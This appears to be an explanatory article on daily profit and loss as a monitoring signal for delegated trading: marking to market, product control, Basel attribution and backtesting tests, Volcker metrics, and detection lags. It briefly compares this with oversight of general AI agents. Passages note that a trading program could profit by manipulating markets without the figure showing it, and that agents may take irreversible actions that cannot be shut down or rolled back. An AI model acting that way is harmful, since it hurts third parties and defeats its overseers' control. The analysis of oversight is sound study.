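# Daily profit and loss as the signal for monitoring delegated trading, and what AI agents on other tasks lack

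## What daily profit and loss is and why firms supervise traders by it

Daily profit and loss, or P&L, is the change in the value of a set of investments over one day, including the day's trades, fees and the cost of any borrowed money. Banks, hedge funds and other trading firms calculate it for each trader, each desk and the whole firm, usually after the markets close. It gives whoever put up the money a prompt measure, in currency, of how the trading is going, whether or not the trader wants to report anything.

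Daily profit and loss has lately drawn interest from outside finance, as companies have begun to give AI systems work that nobody follows step by step. Trading is an obvious precedent, since firms have let computer programs buy and sell with real money for decades. How far that precedent applies depends a good deal on how the daily figure helps supervisors.

### From a price to a daily figure

A position is a holding that gains or loses money as a price moves, such as 1,000 shares in a company. A trader's positions together make up a book. The mark is the price at which the firm values a position at a given moment. Marking to market means valuing positions at current market prices instead of the prices the trader paid.

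The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international standards for banks, sets a minimum for the practice in its *Prudent valuation guidance*. The guidance defines marking to market as valuing positions at least daily, at readily available close-out prices from independent sources. A close-out price is what the bank would receive or pay to exit the position now. Exchange prices qualify, as do quotes from several reputable brokers. Where no such price exists, a bank may value the position with a model, but it must show that the result is prudent.

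Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares at $50 on Monday. The shares close at $51 that day and at $48 on Tuesday. On Wednesday the trader sells 400 of them at $49 and pays a $20 fee, and the shares close at $47.

| Day | Trade | Closing mark | Daily profit and loss | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | buys 1,000 at $50 | $51 | +$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Tuesday | none | $48 | −$3,000 | −$2,000 |
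| Wednesday | sells 400 at $49, $20 fee | $47 | −$220 | −$2,220 |

Tuesday's figure is −$3,000, although the trader is only $2,000 down on the purchase, because each day starts from the previous evening's mark. Wednesday takes a little more arithmetic. The 400 shares went for $1 more than Tuesday's mark (+$400), the remaining 600 lost $1 each (−$600), and the fee came off the top. In general:

daily profit and loss = value of the book tonight − value last night + cash from sales − cash spent on purchases − fees − financing

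Had the trader borrowed the original $50,000 at 5% a year, interest would take off roughly another $7 a day.

Until Wednesday the whole loss was unrealised, meaning that the trader still held the position. On Wednesday he sold 400 shares at $1 below cost, which realised a $400 loss and left $1,800 unrealised on the other 600. Supervisors need open positions marked to market because a firm that recorded only realised results would have shown no loss on Tuesday night, and the trader could have kept it that way for as long as he refused to sell.

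Banks also calculate the same day's P&L in other ways for other purposes. In the Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology*, "actual P&L" leaves out fees and commissions, so Wednesday's is −$200. "Hypothetical P&L" revalues the previous night's positions at the new closing prices, as if nobody had traded, which gives −$1,000. The trader saved the $800 difference by selling 400 shares at $49 before they fell to $47. Some banks also separate a trade's first-day P&L from its later P&L. The book chapter *Review of Mark-to-Market P&L* describes a split in which Monday's $1,000 would count as "new trade P&L" and everything from Tuesday on as mark-to-market P&L.

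Regulators require daily valuation for only part of what a bank owns. The Basel Committee's *Boundary between the banking book and the trading book* requires a bank to value everything in its trading book daily and record any change in its profit and loss account. The trading book cannot include anything the bank is legally unable to sell or fully hedge. Unlisted shares, direct holdings of real estate, and loans to consumers and small firms must go in the banking book. So trading desks have a good daily figure partly because these rules keep assets that are hard to price out of the trading book. Nobody has similarly removed the hard-to-value tasks from the work of an AI system that writes software or answers letters.

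### The delegation problem

The owner of the capital is seldom the person trading it. Economists call this an agency relationship, in which a principal delegates work to an agent, who in this literature is usually a person or a firm. According to *Agency Theory*, Eisenhardt's (1989) review of the field, the arrangement becomes a problem when the two parties want different things and the principal finds it difficult or expensive to verify what the agent is doing.

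Trading meets both conditions. A trader on a bonus may like risk more than the people whose money he trades. Watching him is expensive and of limited use, because a manager who saw every order would still have to judge whether each was sensible, which is the skill she hired him for. She cannot even look at every order from an algorithm that sends thousands a minute.

According to Eisenhardt, a principal can either pay for information about the agent's behaviour, through reports, budgets or extra layers of management, or tie the agent's reward to outcomes. But outcomes also depend on economic conditions and competitors, so rewarding them makes the agent bear risk he cannot control. It also requires an outcome that someone can measure, and Eisenhardt says this fails for tasks that take a long time, are done jointly or have "soft" results.

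Most of the evidence Eisenhardt reviews is about how firms choose contracts. In Anderson's 1985 study of electronics companies, the difficulty of measuring outcomes was the strongest predictor of whether a company kept its own sales force, which it supervised by behaviour, or used outside representatives, whom it paid by results. Companies were more likely to use their own staff when outcomes were hard to measure. Eisenhardt notes that studies of this kind assume, without testing it directly, that firms pick the more efficient contract, so they are better evidence of what managers believe than of what works.

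Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, uses the parts division of a large company to explain why prices are so useful. Its purchasing department had 22 employees and bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers, while the warehouse that stored and shipped the parts had about 1,400 employees. According to Ouchi, a purchasing officer doesn't have to find out whether a supplier works efficiently, because he can ask three or four manufacturers for a price and compare their answers. A warehouse foreman has only rules, so he must watch the workers and check what they do against the rules.

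The headcounts are weaker evidence than they seem. Packing boxes takes many workers under any system of control, and the purchasing department had 3 managers among its 22 people, a slightly higher share than the warehouse's roughly 150 among 1,400. Prices let the department avoid inspecting suppliers but did not clearly reduce the work of supervising its own staff.

Ouchi's more lasting contribution is a grid that classifies work by whether the supervisor understands how it produces its result and whether she can measure that result. In a tin-can plant she understands the process, so watching the machines is enough. In a fashion boutique nobody can write down what makes a good buyer, but the shop records sales, markdowns and profit margins, so it judges its buyers by those. The Apollo moon programme could have been supervised by process or by result, and it monitored every step because one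 failure would have been ruinous. Neither method works in a corporate research laboratory, because the value of a discovery may not be clear for decades. Such laboratories rely on careful selection of staff and a shared professional culture.

In practice, banks monitor both how traders work and what they earn, although a trading desk is usually grouped with the boutique, where supervision relies on results. The Basel Committee's *Definition of trading desk* calls for a head trader with direct oversight, written mandates and trading limits. It also calls for profit and loss reports at least weekly, open to review by product control (the staff, independent of the traders, who calculate and sign off the daily figure).

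### The claim, and the lag it is about

The strongest argument for supervising traders by daily profit and loss is that the market prices the outcome every day, so the firm finds a failing trader or algorithm within hours or days. The supervisor does not need to understand the strategy or rely on the trader's honesty, because the price comes from strangers trading with their own money. Daily supervision also roughly limits the damage, since a firm that checks every evening and stops the trading at a set loss should lose little more than it would in a bad day or two.

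The book chapter *Mark to Market* presents daily valuation as a risk control that lets business leaders track how each strategy is doing. It also warns that the holder of a hard-to-sell position may not be able to trade at the reported price, and that many financial disasters have arisen from details of marking and risk limits.

The claim implies a short detection lag, which is the time from the start of a failure to when the person responsible knows of it. Losses accumulate during this lag. If a failing strategy loses r dollars a day on average, the total loss is roughly r × (detection lag + the time needed to stop the strategy).

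The lag includes the time it takes for the harm to reach the figure, for the firm to produce the figure, and for someone to read it and conclude that something is wrong. Daily marking shortens the first two parts, often to less than a day, but does much less to shorten the last. For example, if a strategy's average daily result falls from a $500 gain to a $500 loss, and ordinary swings are several thousand dollars either way, the manager can learn little from any one evening's figure, even though it is accurate. She needs statistics to work out how many evenings' figures are enough.

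In algorithmic trading, the lag can last years. In January 2025 the investment firm Two Sigma settled charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for a total of $90 million. According to *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), a blog post from CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, a researcher had changed the firm's live trading models without adequate oversight for nearly four years. The SEC blamed weak internal controls. The case is good evidence against "hours or days" as a general rule, but the post doesn't report the firm's daily results over that time, so we can learn little from it about why those figures did not help sooner.

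### Five properties of a good signal

Whether a number can stand in for watching the work depends on five things:

1. It is prompt: it arrives soon after the events it measures.
2. It comes in one unit, so that a supervisor can add results up, compare two traders and set a threshold.
3. It is clear against noise: a real failure moves it by more than chance usually does.
4. The supervised party would find it hard to alter.
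5. It covers the harm that matters to the people on whose behalf the supervisor acts.

Some of Eisenhardt's hard cases correspond to these properties. Slow tasks lack the first, and tasks whose results are hard to measure lack the second. Outcome uncertainty, which in her account pushes firms towards watching behaviour, corresponds to the third. Her remaining hard case is joint effort, which makes it unclear whose result the number measures. Trading firms have largely dealt with this through bookkeeping. The Basel Committee's standard for trading desks assigns every trading account to a single desk.

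Profit and loss on listed shares does very well on the first two properties, and how well it does on the third depends on the strategy. It is weaker on the fourth than people tend to assume, because the Basel Committee allows dealers to do the daily marking themselves as long as an independent unit verifies the prices at least monthly. It falls short on the fifth because it counts only the firm's own money. If a program profits by manipulating the market, the figure goes up even though other people bear the loss.

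A measure can be very good on one of these properties and useless on another. For example, a count of emails sent is instant and exact, but it leaves out nearly everything a manager would want to know about the emails.

### General agents

A general agent is an AI system that carries out open-ended tasks, such as writing software or handling correspondence. Most current ones run on a large language model, a program trained on text, and act through tools. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) gives typical examples: agents that operate a web browser, coding agents with access to a company's code, customer-service agents, and agents that work through email and calendars. It includes trading agents as another application. Gong's *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) describes how older financial programs automated one step, such as a forecast, while newer agents can run the whole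 sequence from gathering information to placing the order.

A supervisor who hands capital to an algorithm is in much the same position as one who hands it to a trader, because she cannot keep up with the decisions. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) points out that no human can review a trading decision that must happen within a second. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) extends the difficulty to AI agents in general, which may work at superhuman speed and scale and whose reasoning people understand poorly. Close supervision would also take away the benefit of delegating, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues at more length. In the CFA Institute post's account of automated investing, humans design the trading system, including its limits and its rules for when to call someone, instead of deciding on the trades themselves.

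Investors accept an algorithm whose individual trades nobody checks, but on terms that include a price for every position by the evening. Their example doesn't show that a company should accept an agent whose individual emails to customers nobody checks, because the results of those emails appear in what the customers do over the following months. Some of what the agent does is also final, whereas a trader who has bought the wrong shares can sell them the next morning at a known cost. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that when agents take consequential and irreversible actions, it may not be possible to shut the system down or roll back its work.

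## How the daily figure is produced and checked

Prices come from the market, but the firm has to calculate the profit figure itself. It needs a correct list of what it holds and a fair price for every item, and it needs departments that never trade to check both. These checks are the main reason the figure is hard for a trader to alter.

### From the trade to the closing mark

The process starts with trade capture. When a trader or an algorithm buys or sells, the firm's systems record the instrument, quantity, price, time, trading account and counterparty (the firm on the other side). All later calculations start from these records. In the earlier example, the trader sold 400 shares at $49 on Wednesday. If someone had entered the sale as a purchase, the book would show 1,400 shares instead of 600, and the day's result would be −$1,820 instead of −$220, even though every market price in the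 calculation was correct.

Firms catch such errors through reconciliation, which means comparing their records with someone else's. For shares, the other record usually comes from a broker or a custodian, a bank that holds securities for its clients. For futures and many swaps, it comes from a clearing house, a company that steps between buyer and seller and guarantees the trade to both. The clearing house revalues the positions itself, normally every day, and collects cash from whoever has lost money. If the firm's book shows a $50,000 gain on a futures position and the clearing house asks it to pay $50,000, someone has to find out why by the next morning.

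Private deals between two firms are harder to check because only the counterparty holds a matching record. Back-office staff ask the counterparty in writing to confirm the terms. This works only if they contact it directly and follow up when it doesn't answer, and traders with something to hide have exploited failures to do either.

Once the positions agree, the firm marks them. The Basel Committee tells banks to use the more prudent of the buyers' and sellers' quotes, unless the bank is a significant market-maker (a firm that stands ready to both buy and sell) and can exit at the midpoint. If buyers bid $46.95 for the trader's 600 remaining shares and sellers ask $47.05, the prudent value is $28,170, $30 less than at the midpoint. The difference is trivial for shares in a large listed company, but it can exceed a day's profit on a bond that seldom trades.

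Some outside prices are better evidence than others. The Basel Committee's *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026) tell banks to consider how many independent sources quote a price, how far apart the quotes are, how old they are, and whether they are binding or only indicative. A price from a forced sale may be a poor guide to the asset's value.

### Verification, reserves and sign-off

Independent price verification is a second check on the marks. A unit outside the trading desk gets its own prices for the same positions and challenges any of the desk's marks that differ too much. Under the Basel Committee's guidelines, the unit must get its prices independently of the desk, and traders must not have final approval of any valuation. Under the same guidelines, banks should also set numerical thresholds, where possible, for the price gap that triggers a review of the valuation model.

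The Basel Committee accepts a monthly minimum for this check because, it argues, objective marking should by itself reveal any error or bias in pricing. That argument is convincing for a share marked at the exchange's closing price. It is much less convincing where the desk uses its own judgment, because a wrong mark can then stay in the daily figure for about 20 trading days, until the next monthly check. The Committee does expect banks to verify prices more often where the market or the trading activity calls for it.

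The bank then subtracts reserves, which the Basel texts call valuation adjustments, from a position's value to cover costs or uncertainty that the price leaves out. The Basel Committee expects banks to consider, among other things, the cost of closing out the position, funding costs, early termination and the risk that a valuation model is wrong.

Suppose a bank holds bonds with a market value of $1,000,000 and expects to lose $15,000 selling them. It records them at $985,000 and treats the difference as a reserve. Creating the reserve lowers that day's profit by $15,000, and releasing it later raises profit by the same amount, even if the bonds' price has not changed that day. A trader who controlled his own reserves could use them to shift profit from good months to bad ones. The guidelines therefore call for an independent control group to authorise each adjustment and monitor it afterwards.

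Reserves can also leave a bank with two defensible values for one holding. According to the Basel Committee, a bank may not discount a large block of actively traded securities in its financial statements merely because the block is large, but it may consider such a discount for risk management. The financial statements then show the higher value. Someone supervising the risk usually wants the lower one, because it is closer to what the bank would collect in a hurried sale.

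Traders normally send in their own estimate of the day's result, often called the flash. Product control calculates the official figure from the reconciled positions and the marks, investigates any large difference from the flash, and signs the result off. A trader who knows his book well should estimate his result closely. If he is often wrong, either his records are poor or he does not understand his risks, and a manager has reason to look into either problem.

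### The three levels of fair value

Fair value is the price a firm would get for an asset in an orderly sale on the day of valuation. The international accounting standard IFRS 13 and its American counterpart, ASC 820, sort fair values into three levels by the inputs used to measure them.

| Level | What the value rests on | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unadjusted prices for the identical item in an active market | Shares in a large listed company |
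| 2 | Other observable inputs, such as prices of similar items or market interest rates | An ordinary interest-rate swap |
| 3 | At least one important input that nobody can observe in a market | A long-dated option on an asset that seldom trades |

A value takes the level of its least observable significant input. An option valued from five observable inputs and one guess is therefore Level 3 if the guess significantly affects the result.

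The daily figure becomes less reliable further down the table because outside sources determine less of it. An option, for example, is a contract that gives the holder the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. Its value depends partly on volatility, or how much the market expects the underlying price to swing. Suppose a position in options gains or loses $5,000 for every percentage point change in volatility. If the options trade actively, their closing prices imply a volatility figure, which leaves little room for dispute. If nobody trades anything similar, and informed people could estimate volatility at anywhere from 20% to 23%, the position's value is uncertain by $15,000.

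That uncertainty affects the daily figure in an odd way. If the bank assumes 20% every evening, the error mostly cancels out when it subtracts last night's value from tonight's, so the daily results look calm. When somebody revises the assumption to 23%, the whole $15,000 arrives on one day, although the reason for the revision may have built up over months. (Infrequent pricing also makes such assets look less risky than they are, which is a separate problem.)

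Level 3 values are also easier to influence. The trader who holds an unusual option often knows the most about it, and the verification unit may have only one broker to ask. The Basel Committee suggests adjusting the valuation in that case. It also requires staff independent of the trading desk to develop or approve the bank's own valuation models. A sale is the best evidence of value, and the Committee's guidelines include test trades among the possible cross-checks. In a test trade, the bank sells a small part of the position and compares the price with the model's value. But a bank can't do this every evening, and the price of a small sale may be a poor guide to the price of the rest.

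The guidelines treat any value not established by an actual transaction as uncertain. They ask banks to assess this uncertainty explicitly, with a number where possible, and to report it to senior management as often as they report the values themselves. A manager who sees "+$4,000, give or take $15,000" will treat the result differently from one who sees "+$4,000". The guidelines state what banks are expected to do, though, and do not prove that banks generally report this way.

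### Splitting the result into its causes

Profit-and-loss attribution measures how much of the finished figure the day's known market moves can explain. The earlier checks cover only positions and prices. The Basel Committee calls attribution a key aspect of valuation control and wants banks to give priority to portfolios whose valuation is most uncertain.

For a book of options on one share, the usual formula is:

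explained result = delta × change in price + ½ × gamma × (change in price)² + vega × change in volatility + time decay + result of new trades − fees

unexplained rest = reported result − explained result

Delta is the change in the book's value for a $1 rise in the share price, if nothing else changes. Gamma is the change in delta for that same $1 rise. Vega is the change in the book's value for a one-percentage-point rise in volatility. Time decay is the change in value as a day passes, normally a loss for the owner of options. Books with bonds or currencies add similar terms for interest rates and exchange rates.

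Suppose a book starts the day with a delta of 10,000, a gamma of 1,000, a vega of $5,000 per point and time decay of −$1,500. The share price falls by $2, volatility rises by one point, and nobody trades.

| Source | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | 10,000 × (−$2) | −$20,000 |
| Gamma | ½ × 1,000 × (−2)² | +$2,000 |
| Vega | $5,000 × 1 | +$5,000 |
| Time decay | one day | −$1,500 |
| New trades and fees | none | $0 |
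| **Explained result** | | **−$14,500** |
| Reported result | | +$3,000 |
| **Unexplained rest** | | **+$17,500** |

The gamma term is easier to understand without the formula. As the price falls by $2, delta shrinks from 10,000 to 8,000, so the book loses an average of $9,000 for each dollar the price falls. The total loss is $18,000, the sum of the delta and gamma lines.

The desk reports a profit of $3,000 on a day when it should have lost $14,500. Several different events could produce this $17,500 gap. The desk may have marked its options at a volatility 3.5 points too high (3.5 × $5,000). Someone may have sold 10,000 shares early in the day at $1.75 above the close, in a trade that the attribution left out. The book may also contain a risk that the formula omits, such as a change in the expected dividend.

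The formula is only an approximation. It ignores smaller effects, such as the way vega changes as the share price moves, and these grow when prices move sharply. Product control would normally check whether they matter by revaluing the whole book with the day's closing inputs. If full revaluation also gives about −$14,500, the approximation isn't the problem.

### Why an unexplained profit needs the same inquiry

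An unexplained profit needs investigating as much as an unexplained loss, because a $17,500 gap in either direction means that the bank's description of the book is wrong by that amount. If the gap comes from a risk missing from the formula, the same risk can cost the bank $17,500 tomorrow. If it comes from a bad mark, the profit doesn't exist, and the bank will have to reverse it, perhaps after paying a bonus on it.

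Reported profits also deserve more suspicion than reported losses. A trader whose figure is too low has good reason to complain to product control, and will probably do so the same evening, but nobody on the desk has an equal interest in reporting a figure that is too high. Even if errors start out evenly split between gains and losses, the ones that survive will therefore tend to be gains. This can happen even when traders are honest, if they are quicker to notice mistakes that hurt them.

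Inquiries take time, and a book with thousands of positions has some unexplained profit or loss every day, so product control needs a tolerance below which it doesn't investigate. A limit set as a percentage of the day's profit works badly, because on a quiet day the profit may be close to zero and even a trivial gap can exceed the limit. A limit based on the size of the book's usual daily swings avoids this.

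A daily limit alone also misses small errors that always point the same way, but a running total exposes them. Suppose the limit is $5,000 and the unexplained rest is +$500 every day. No single day triggers an inquiry, yet after a year of 250 trading days the total is $125,000. If each $500 gap were equally likely to be positive or negative, the total would typically be around $8,000 in either direction.

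### How bank regulators use the figure

Banks must hold capital against possible trading losses. Under the Basel standard, a bank can calculate the amount with a formula set by regulators, called the standardised approach, or ask to use its own risk models. A bank that uses its own models must show that they fit the daily profit and loss of each trading desk.

One of the tests is backtesting, which compares each day's loss with the model's value-at-risk, a loss the desk should exceed only rarely if the model is accurate. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* counts the days in the past 12 months on which the loss was larger than predicted, using both the desk's actual and hypothetical results. A desk loses the right to use the model if it has more than 12 such days at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. These limits are almost five times the averages for an accurate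 model, which are about 2.5 and 6.25 days. A day for which the bank can't produce the profit figure also counts as a failure, so the bank gains nothing by losing the data.

The Basel Committee's profit-and-loss attribution test compares two daily series for a trading desk over the latest 250 trading days. One is the desk's hypothetical profit and loss, calculated with the same pricing models as the reported daily figure. The other is risk-theoretical profit and loss, which the desk's risk model produces for the same day. Risk models usually simplify, and the test is meant to find out whether the simplifications matter. Despite its name, the test is separate from product control's daily attribution.

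It uses two statistics:

- **Spearman correlation.** The bank ranks the 250 days from worst to best, once by each series, and calculates the correlation between the rankings. A value of 1 means that both series put the days in the same order.
- **Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic.** For any profit level, the bank works out what share of days fell at or below it in each series. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. A value of 0.12 means that at some level the counts differ by 30 days out of 250.

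The rank correlation and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic each catch errors that the other misses. If the risk model shows exactly half the true gain or loss every day, the rankings agree perfectly, and only the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic can reveal the difference. If the model produces the right results on the wrong days, the two distributions match, and only the correlation is poor.

| Zone | Spearman correlation | Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic | Consequence for the desk |
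|---|---|---|---|
| Green | above 0.80, and | below 0.09 | May use the bank's model |
| Amber | neither green nor red | neither green nor red | May use the model, but the bank pays a capital surcharge |
| Red | below 0.70, or | above 0.12 | Must use the standardised approach |

A desk can leave the red zone only by reaching green-zone results and meeting the backtesting limits. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk* (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets) requires banks to apply the tests quarterly. At least 10% of a bank's market risk capital must come from desks that pass, or the bank can no longer use its models at all.

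The 2016 version of the test relied on the mean and variance of the unexplained profit and loss, measured against the desk's ordinary results. Thompson, Luo and Fergusson, in *The profit-and-loss attribution test*, calculated how often desks would fail it under simple assumptions about their profits. KPMG (2018) reported complaints that failure rates were too high and that hedged portfolios failed systematically. A well-hedged desk's gains and losses offset each other, so its daily results are small and even a modest modelling error looks large beside them. Product control has the same problem with percentage limits on quiet days. The Committee proposed the new design in 2018, and an EU regulation published on EUR-Lex has since adopted its two statistics.

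Even in its improved form, the test checks the risk model and gives a supervisor very little information about the trader. It leaves out the day's trades, and a fictitious position that stays in the books overnight enters both series, so they can still agree. A single strange day also barely affects the result. If the two series match perfectly except that the worst day of the year in one is the best day in the other, the Spearman correlation is still about 0.98 and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is no more than 0.004. Those values leave the desk comfortably in the green zone, so somebody in product control has to notice the discrepancy.

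### Where the Basel rules stand

The Basel Committee's standards become law in a jurisdiction only when that jurisdiction adopts them. Adoption of the market risk rules, which the industry calls the FRTB (Fundamental Review of the Trading Book), has been slow. The Committee's text has an effective date of January 2023.

The EU has applied the rest of the Basel III package since January 2025 but postponed the market risk part by two years. *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* (The Brussels Times) reports that in June 2026 the European Commission adopted temporary adjustments to run for three years from 1 January 2027. They include a multiplier that offsets higher capital requirements for the banks affected. The European Parliament and the Council had three months to object, which could be extended by another three. *EU delays new market risk capital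 rules for banks by 3 years* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the adjusted rules start in 2027, although its headline describes this as another delay. Permanent changes were still under discussion in December, when *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reported on the Commission's plans.

US regulators proposed their version on 19 March 2026. The announcement, reprinted in EIN Presswire's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework*, set an 18 June deadline for comments and limited the market risk part to banks with significant trading. Outside the largest banks, the main threshold would rise from $1 billion to $5 billion in trading assets and liabilities, according to a law firm's summary, Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) noted in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that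 the proposal had no compliance date.

Few desks may ever take the attribution test, because banks can avoid it by choosing the standardised approach. Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already operate under the new rules, both chose that approach (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). The EU's June relief did little to encourage European banks to use internal models, according to an October report (Bautzer, 2026, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*). A month later, risk managers expected only a small increase in the use of internal models even after reform (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*). There is therefore little practical experience yet for judging whether the test improves supervision.

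### The Volcker Rule's daily metrics

The Volcker Rule, part of the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, bars banks from most short-term trading for their own profit but lets them make markets for customers and hedge their risks. Permitted and banned trading can look identical from outside, since a market-maker also holds positions that gain and lose value. Regulators therefore ask banks for numbers that might help distinguish the two.

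The 2013 regulations required seven metrics for each trading desk. A 2019 revision cut the list to five, which apply to banks with at least $20 billion in trading assets and liabilities. These banks calculate internal risk limits and their usage, value-at-risk, attribution of profit and loss, positions, and transaction volumes for every trading day.

The attribution metric separates profit or loss on positions held since the previous day from profit or loss on the day's new trades. A market-maker should earn much of its income on new trades, by buying from customers slightly below the market price and selling slightly above it. A desk that earns nearly everything from price moves in old positions looks more like one that is betting. This is suggestive evidence at best, because a market-maker whose customers all want to sell in a falling market will end up with a large inventory, and most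 of its results will then come from price moves even if it did not intend to bet.

Under the 2019 revision, banks send these metrics to regulators within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The regulator may therefore not see a result from early January until the end of April, almost four months after the bank's own managers do.

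## How quickly losses reveal a failing strategy

A bank's managers see each day's trading result months before a regulator does, but even an accurate daily figure may not show them that a strategy has stopped working. In the earlier example, a strategy's average daily result falls from a $500 gain to a $500 loss. If its results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of $5,000, the strategy loses money on 46% of days while it works and on 54% of days after it fails, so four losing days out of seven are almost no evidence that it has failed.

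### The Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio, usually quoted per year, compares a strategy's profit with its noise. It is the average return, minus what the same money would earn in a safe deposit, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. *Two centuries of trend following* (Lempérière, Deremble and colleagues, 2014) leaves out the safe-deposit deduction for futures, which tie up little cash.

Over a year of 250 trading days, the expected result is 250 times the daily average. The standard deviation is only about 15.8 times the daily figure, the square root of 250, because good and bad days partly cancel. The example strategy earns an average of 0.1 daily standard deviations a day while it works, so its annual Sharpe ratio is about 1.6. After it fails, the ratio is about −1.6.

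The same square root limits how precisely anyone can measure the ratio. An estimate from T years of results has a standard error of about 1/√T. If a strategy's true ratio is 1, an estimate from one year's results will fall below 0 or above 2 about a third of the time.

### The time needed to detect a lost edge

Suppose a manager knows what a strategy's Sharpe ratio should be and wants to find out whether it has fallen by an amount Δ. She accepts a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a healthy strategy and wants an 80% chance (the test's power) of catching a failed one.

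To keep false accusations to 5%, she raises the alarm only if the measured ratio is at least 1.645 standard errors below what she expected. For a failed strategy to land beyond that line 80% of the time, its true ratio must be another 0.842 standard errors lower. The fall must therefore equal 2.487 standard errors, and since one standard error is 1/√T:

T = ((1.645 + 0.842) / Δ)² ≈ 6.2 / Δ² years

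| Fall in annual Sharpe ratio | Time needed to detect it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 25 years |
| 1 | about 6.2 years |
| 2 | about 1.5 years |
| 5 | about 62 trading days |
| 10 | about 16 trading days |

The example strategy's ratio falls by 3.2, which takes about 155 trading days, or seven months, to detect. By then the strategy will have lost $77,500 on average.

Mild failures cost more than severe ones by the time this test detects them. A failure half as severe takes four times as long to detect, so the total shortfall against expectations is twice as large. A loss limit may stop the strategy sooner, but it would also stop some healthy strategies.

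Marking the book more often doesn't shorten the wait. Hourly results would give the manager more numbers, but each would contain a smaller share of the day's average profit and relatively more noise. The precision of the average depends on how many years the record covers. She can shorten the wait by pooling strategies that would fail for the same reason. If ten of them have independent daily results and each ratio falls by 1, the combined ratio falls by about 3.2, and the wait drops from 6.2 years to about seven months.

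The calculations so far assume that the manager knows the old ratio exactly. In practice she estimates it from an earlier record, and the errors of the two estimates combine. With a ten-year earlier record, she needs about 16 years to detect a fall of 1, instead of 6.2. If the earlier record is shorter than 6.2 years, no amount of later data will give her 80% power to detect that fall. This is a particular difficulty with AI traders whose records cover only months. Landolfi (2026), in *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion*, uses a deliberately cautious formula and puts the standard error of a ratio of 1 measured over three years at about 0.71. The simpler 1/√T gives 0.58. With either standard error, the true ratio could easily be 0.5 or 1.5.

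Trend following, buying what has been rising and selling what has been falling, is an example of how slowly this evidence builds up. In *Is Trend Still Your Friend?*, Kurth, Eisler and colleagues (2026) simulated several versions of the strategy on about 100 futures contracts. The Sharpe ratio of the fastest version fell from 0.84 in 1995–2009 to 0.12 in 2009–2025. By the formula, a fall of that size takes about 12 years to detect.

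Even with thirty years of data, the difference is only about two standard errors. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that suggests, because 2009 was chosen as the dividing line after the decline was visible. The slowest version's drop from 0.70 to 0.40 is less than one standard error, so it may not have deteriorated at all.

Kurth and colleagues found better evidence when they split total profits by type of contract. After 2008, profits collapsed on contracts whose minimum price step is small relative to their volatility, but held up on contracts where the step is large. A manager who can guess which split to look at can make a comparison like this without waiting for more years of results.

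### How deep and how long a drawdown should be

Managers usually start worrying about a strategy because of a drawdown, the fall in its value from its previous peak, rather than a test of its Sharpe ratio. *Drawdowns* (van Hemert, Ganz and colleagues, 2020) notes that academics rarely calculate the largest drawdown, perhaps because it depends on the order of the returns and is hard to estimate precisely. But asset managers routinely use it to decide where to put money and when to withdraw it.

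In *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017) modelled a healthy strategy's cumulative profit as a random walk with a steady upward drift (Brownian motion with drift). For a ten-year record, they calculated the likely drawdown at the end, which is how far the strategy is below its last peak, and the likely time since that peak.

A healthy strategy has a 5% chance of being in a drawdown deeper than about 1.50/S times its annual standard deviation, where S is the Sharpe ratio, and a 5% chance of being in one longer than about 2.14/S² years. With a ratio of 1 and an annual standard deviation of 10% of capital, those thresholds are 15% of capital and a little over two years. The formulas become less accurate at low ratios, because a ten-year record can't contain a drawdown longer than ten years. Even so, Rej and colleagues calculate that a strategy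 with a ratio of 0.5 has a 5% chance of ending the decade in a drawdown of seven years or more.

The example strategy has a ratio of 1.6 and an annual standard deviation of about $79,000, so its 5% limits are a drawdown of roughly $75,000 or one lasting about ten months.

Rej and colleagues give three possible explanations for a strategy exceeding one of these limits. The strategy may be healthy but unlucky, its true ratio may be lower than the manager believed, or the random-walk model may be wrong, for instance because real results have more extreme days than it allows. The test can't distinguish bad luck from an overestimated ratio. They suggest that the manager lower her estimate of the ratio until the observed drawdown is exactly at the 5% limit. With an annual standard deviation of 10%, a 20% drawdown would lower an assumed ratio of 1 to 0.75. This cautious rule will sometimes lower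 the estimate for a strategy that has only been unlucky.

The speed of a drawdown is also informative. Rej and colleagues calculate that, for a strategy with a ratio of 1.6, a drawdown at the 5% depth is very unlikely to have lasted less than about two months. If the example strategy falls $75,000 below its peak in three days, ordinary bad luck is a poor explanation.

In 2014, Lempérière and colleagues used similar reasoning to judge a flat period for trend following that had begun in 2011. They estimated that a typical drawdown lasts 1/S² years, where S is the Sharpe ratio. At a ratio of 0.7, that is about two years, and four would not be exceptional. They concluded that the recent poor results from following trends of several months were consistent with chance, although results from three-day trends had worsened markedly since 1990. Their conclusion about the slower trends has held up reasonably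 well, since the slowest version in the 2026 study still earned a positive return.

### What changes when returns are not normal

Landolfi extended the random-walk results by simulation. He first checked his simulated drawdowns against the formulas of Rej and colleagues, and they matched closely except at very low ratios. An earlier version of the simulation forced every path to end with the same profit, which made drawdowns look too shallow. He corrected this after readers pointed it out.

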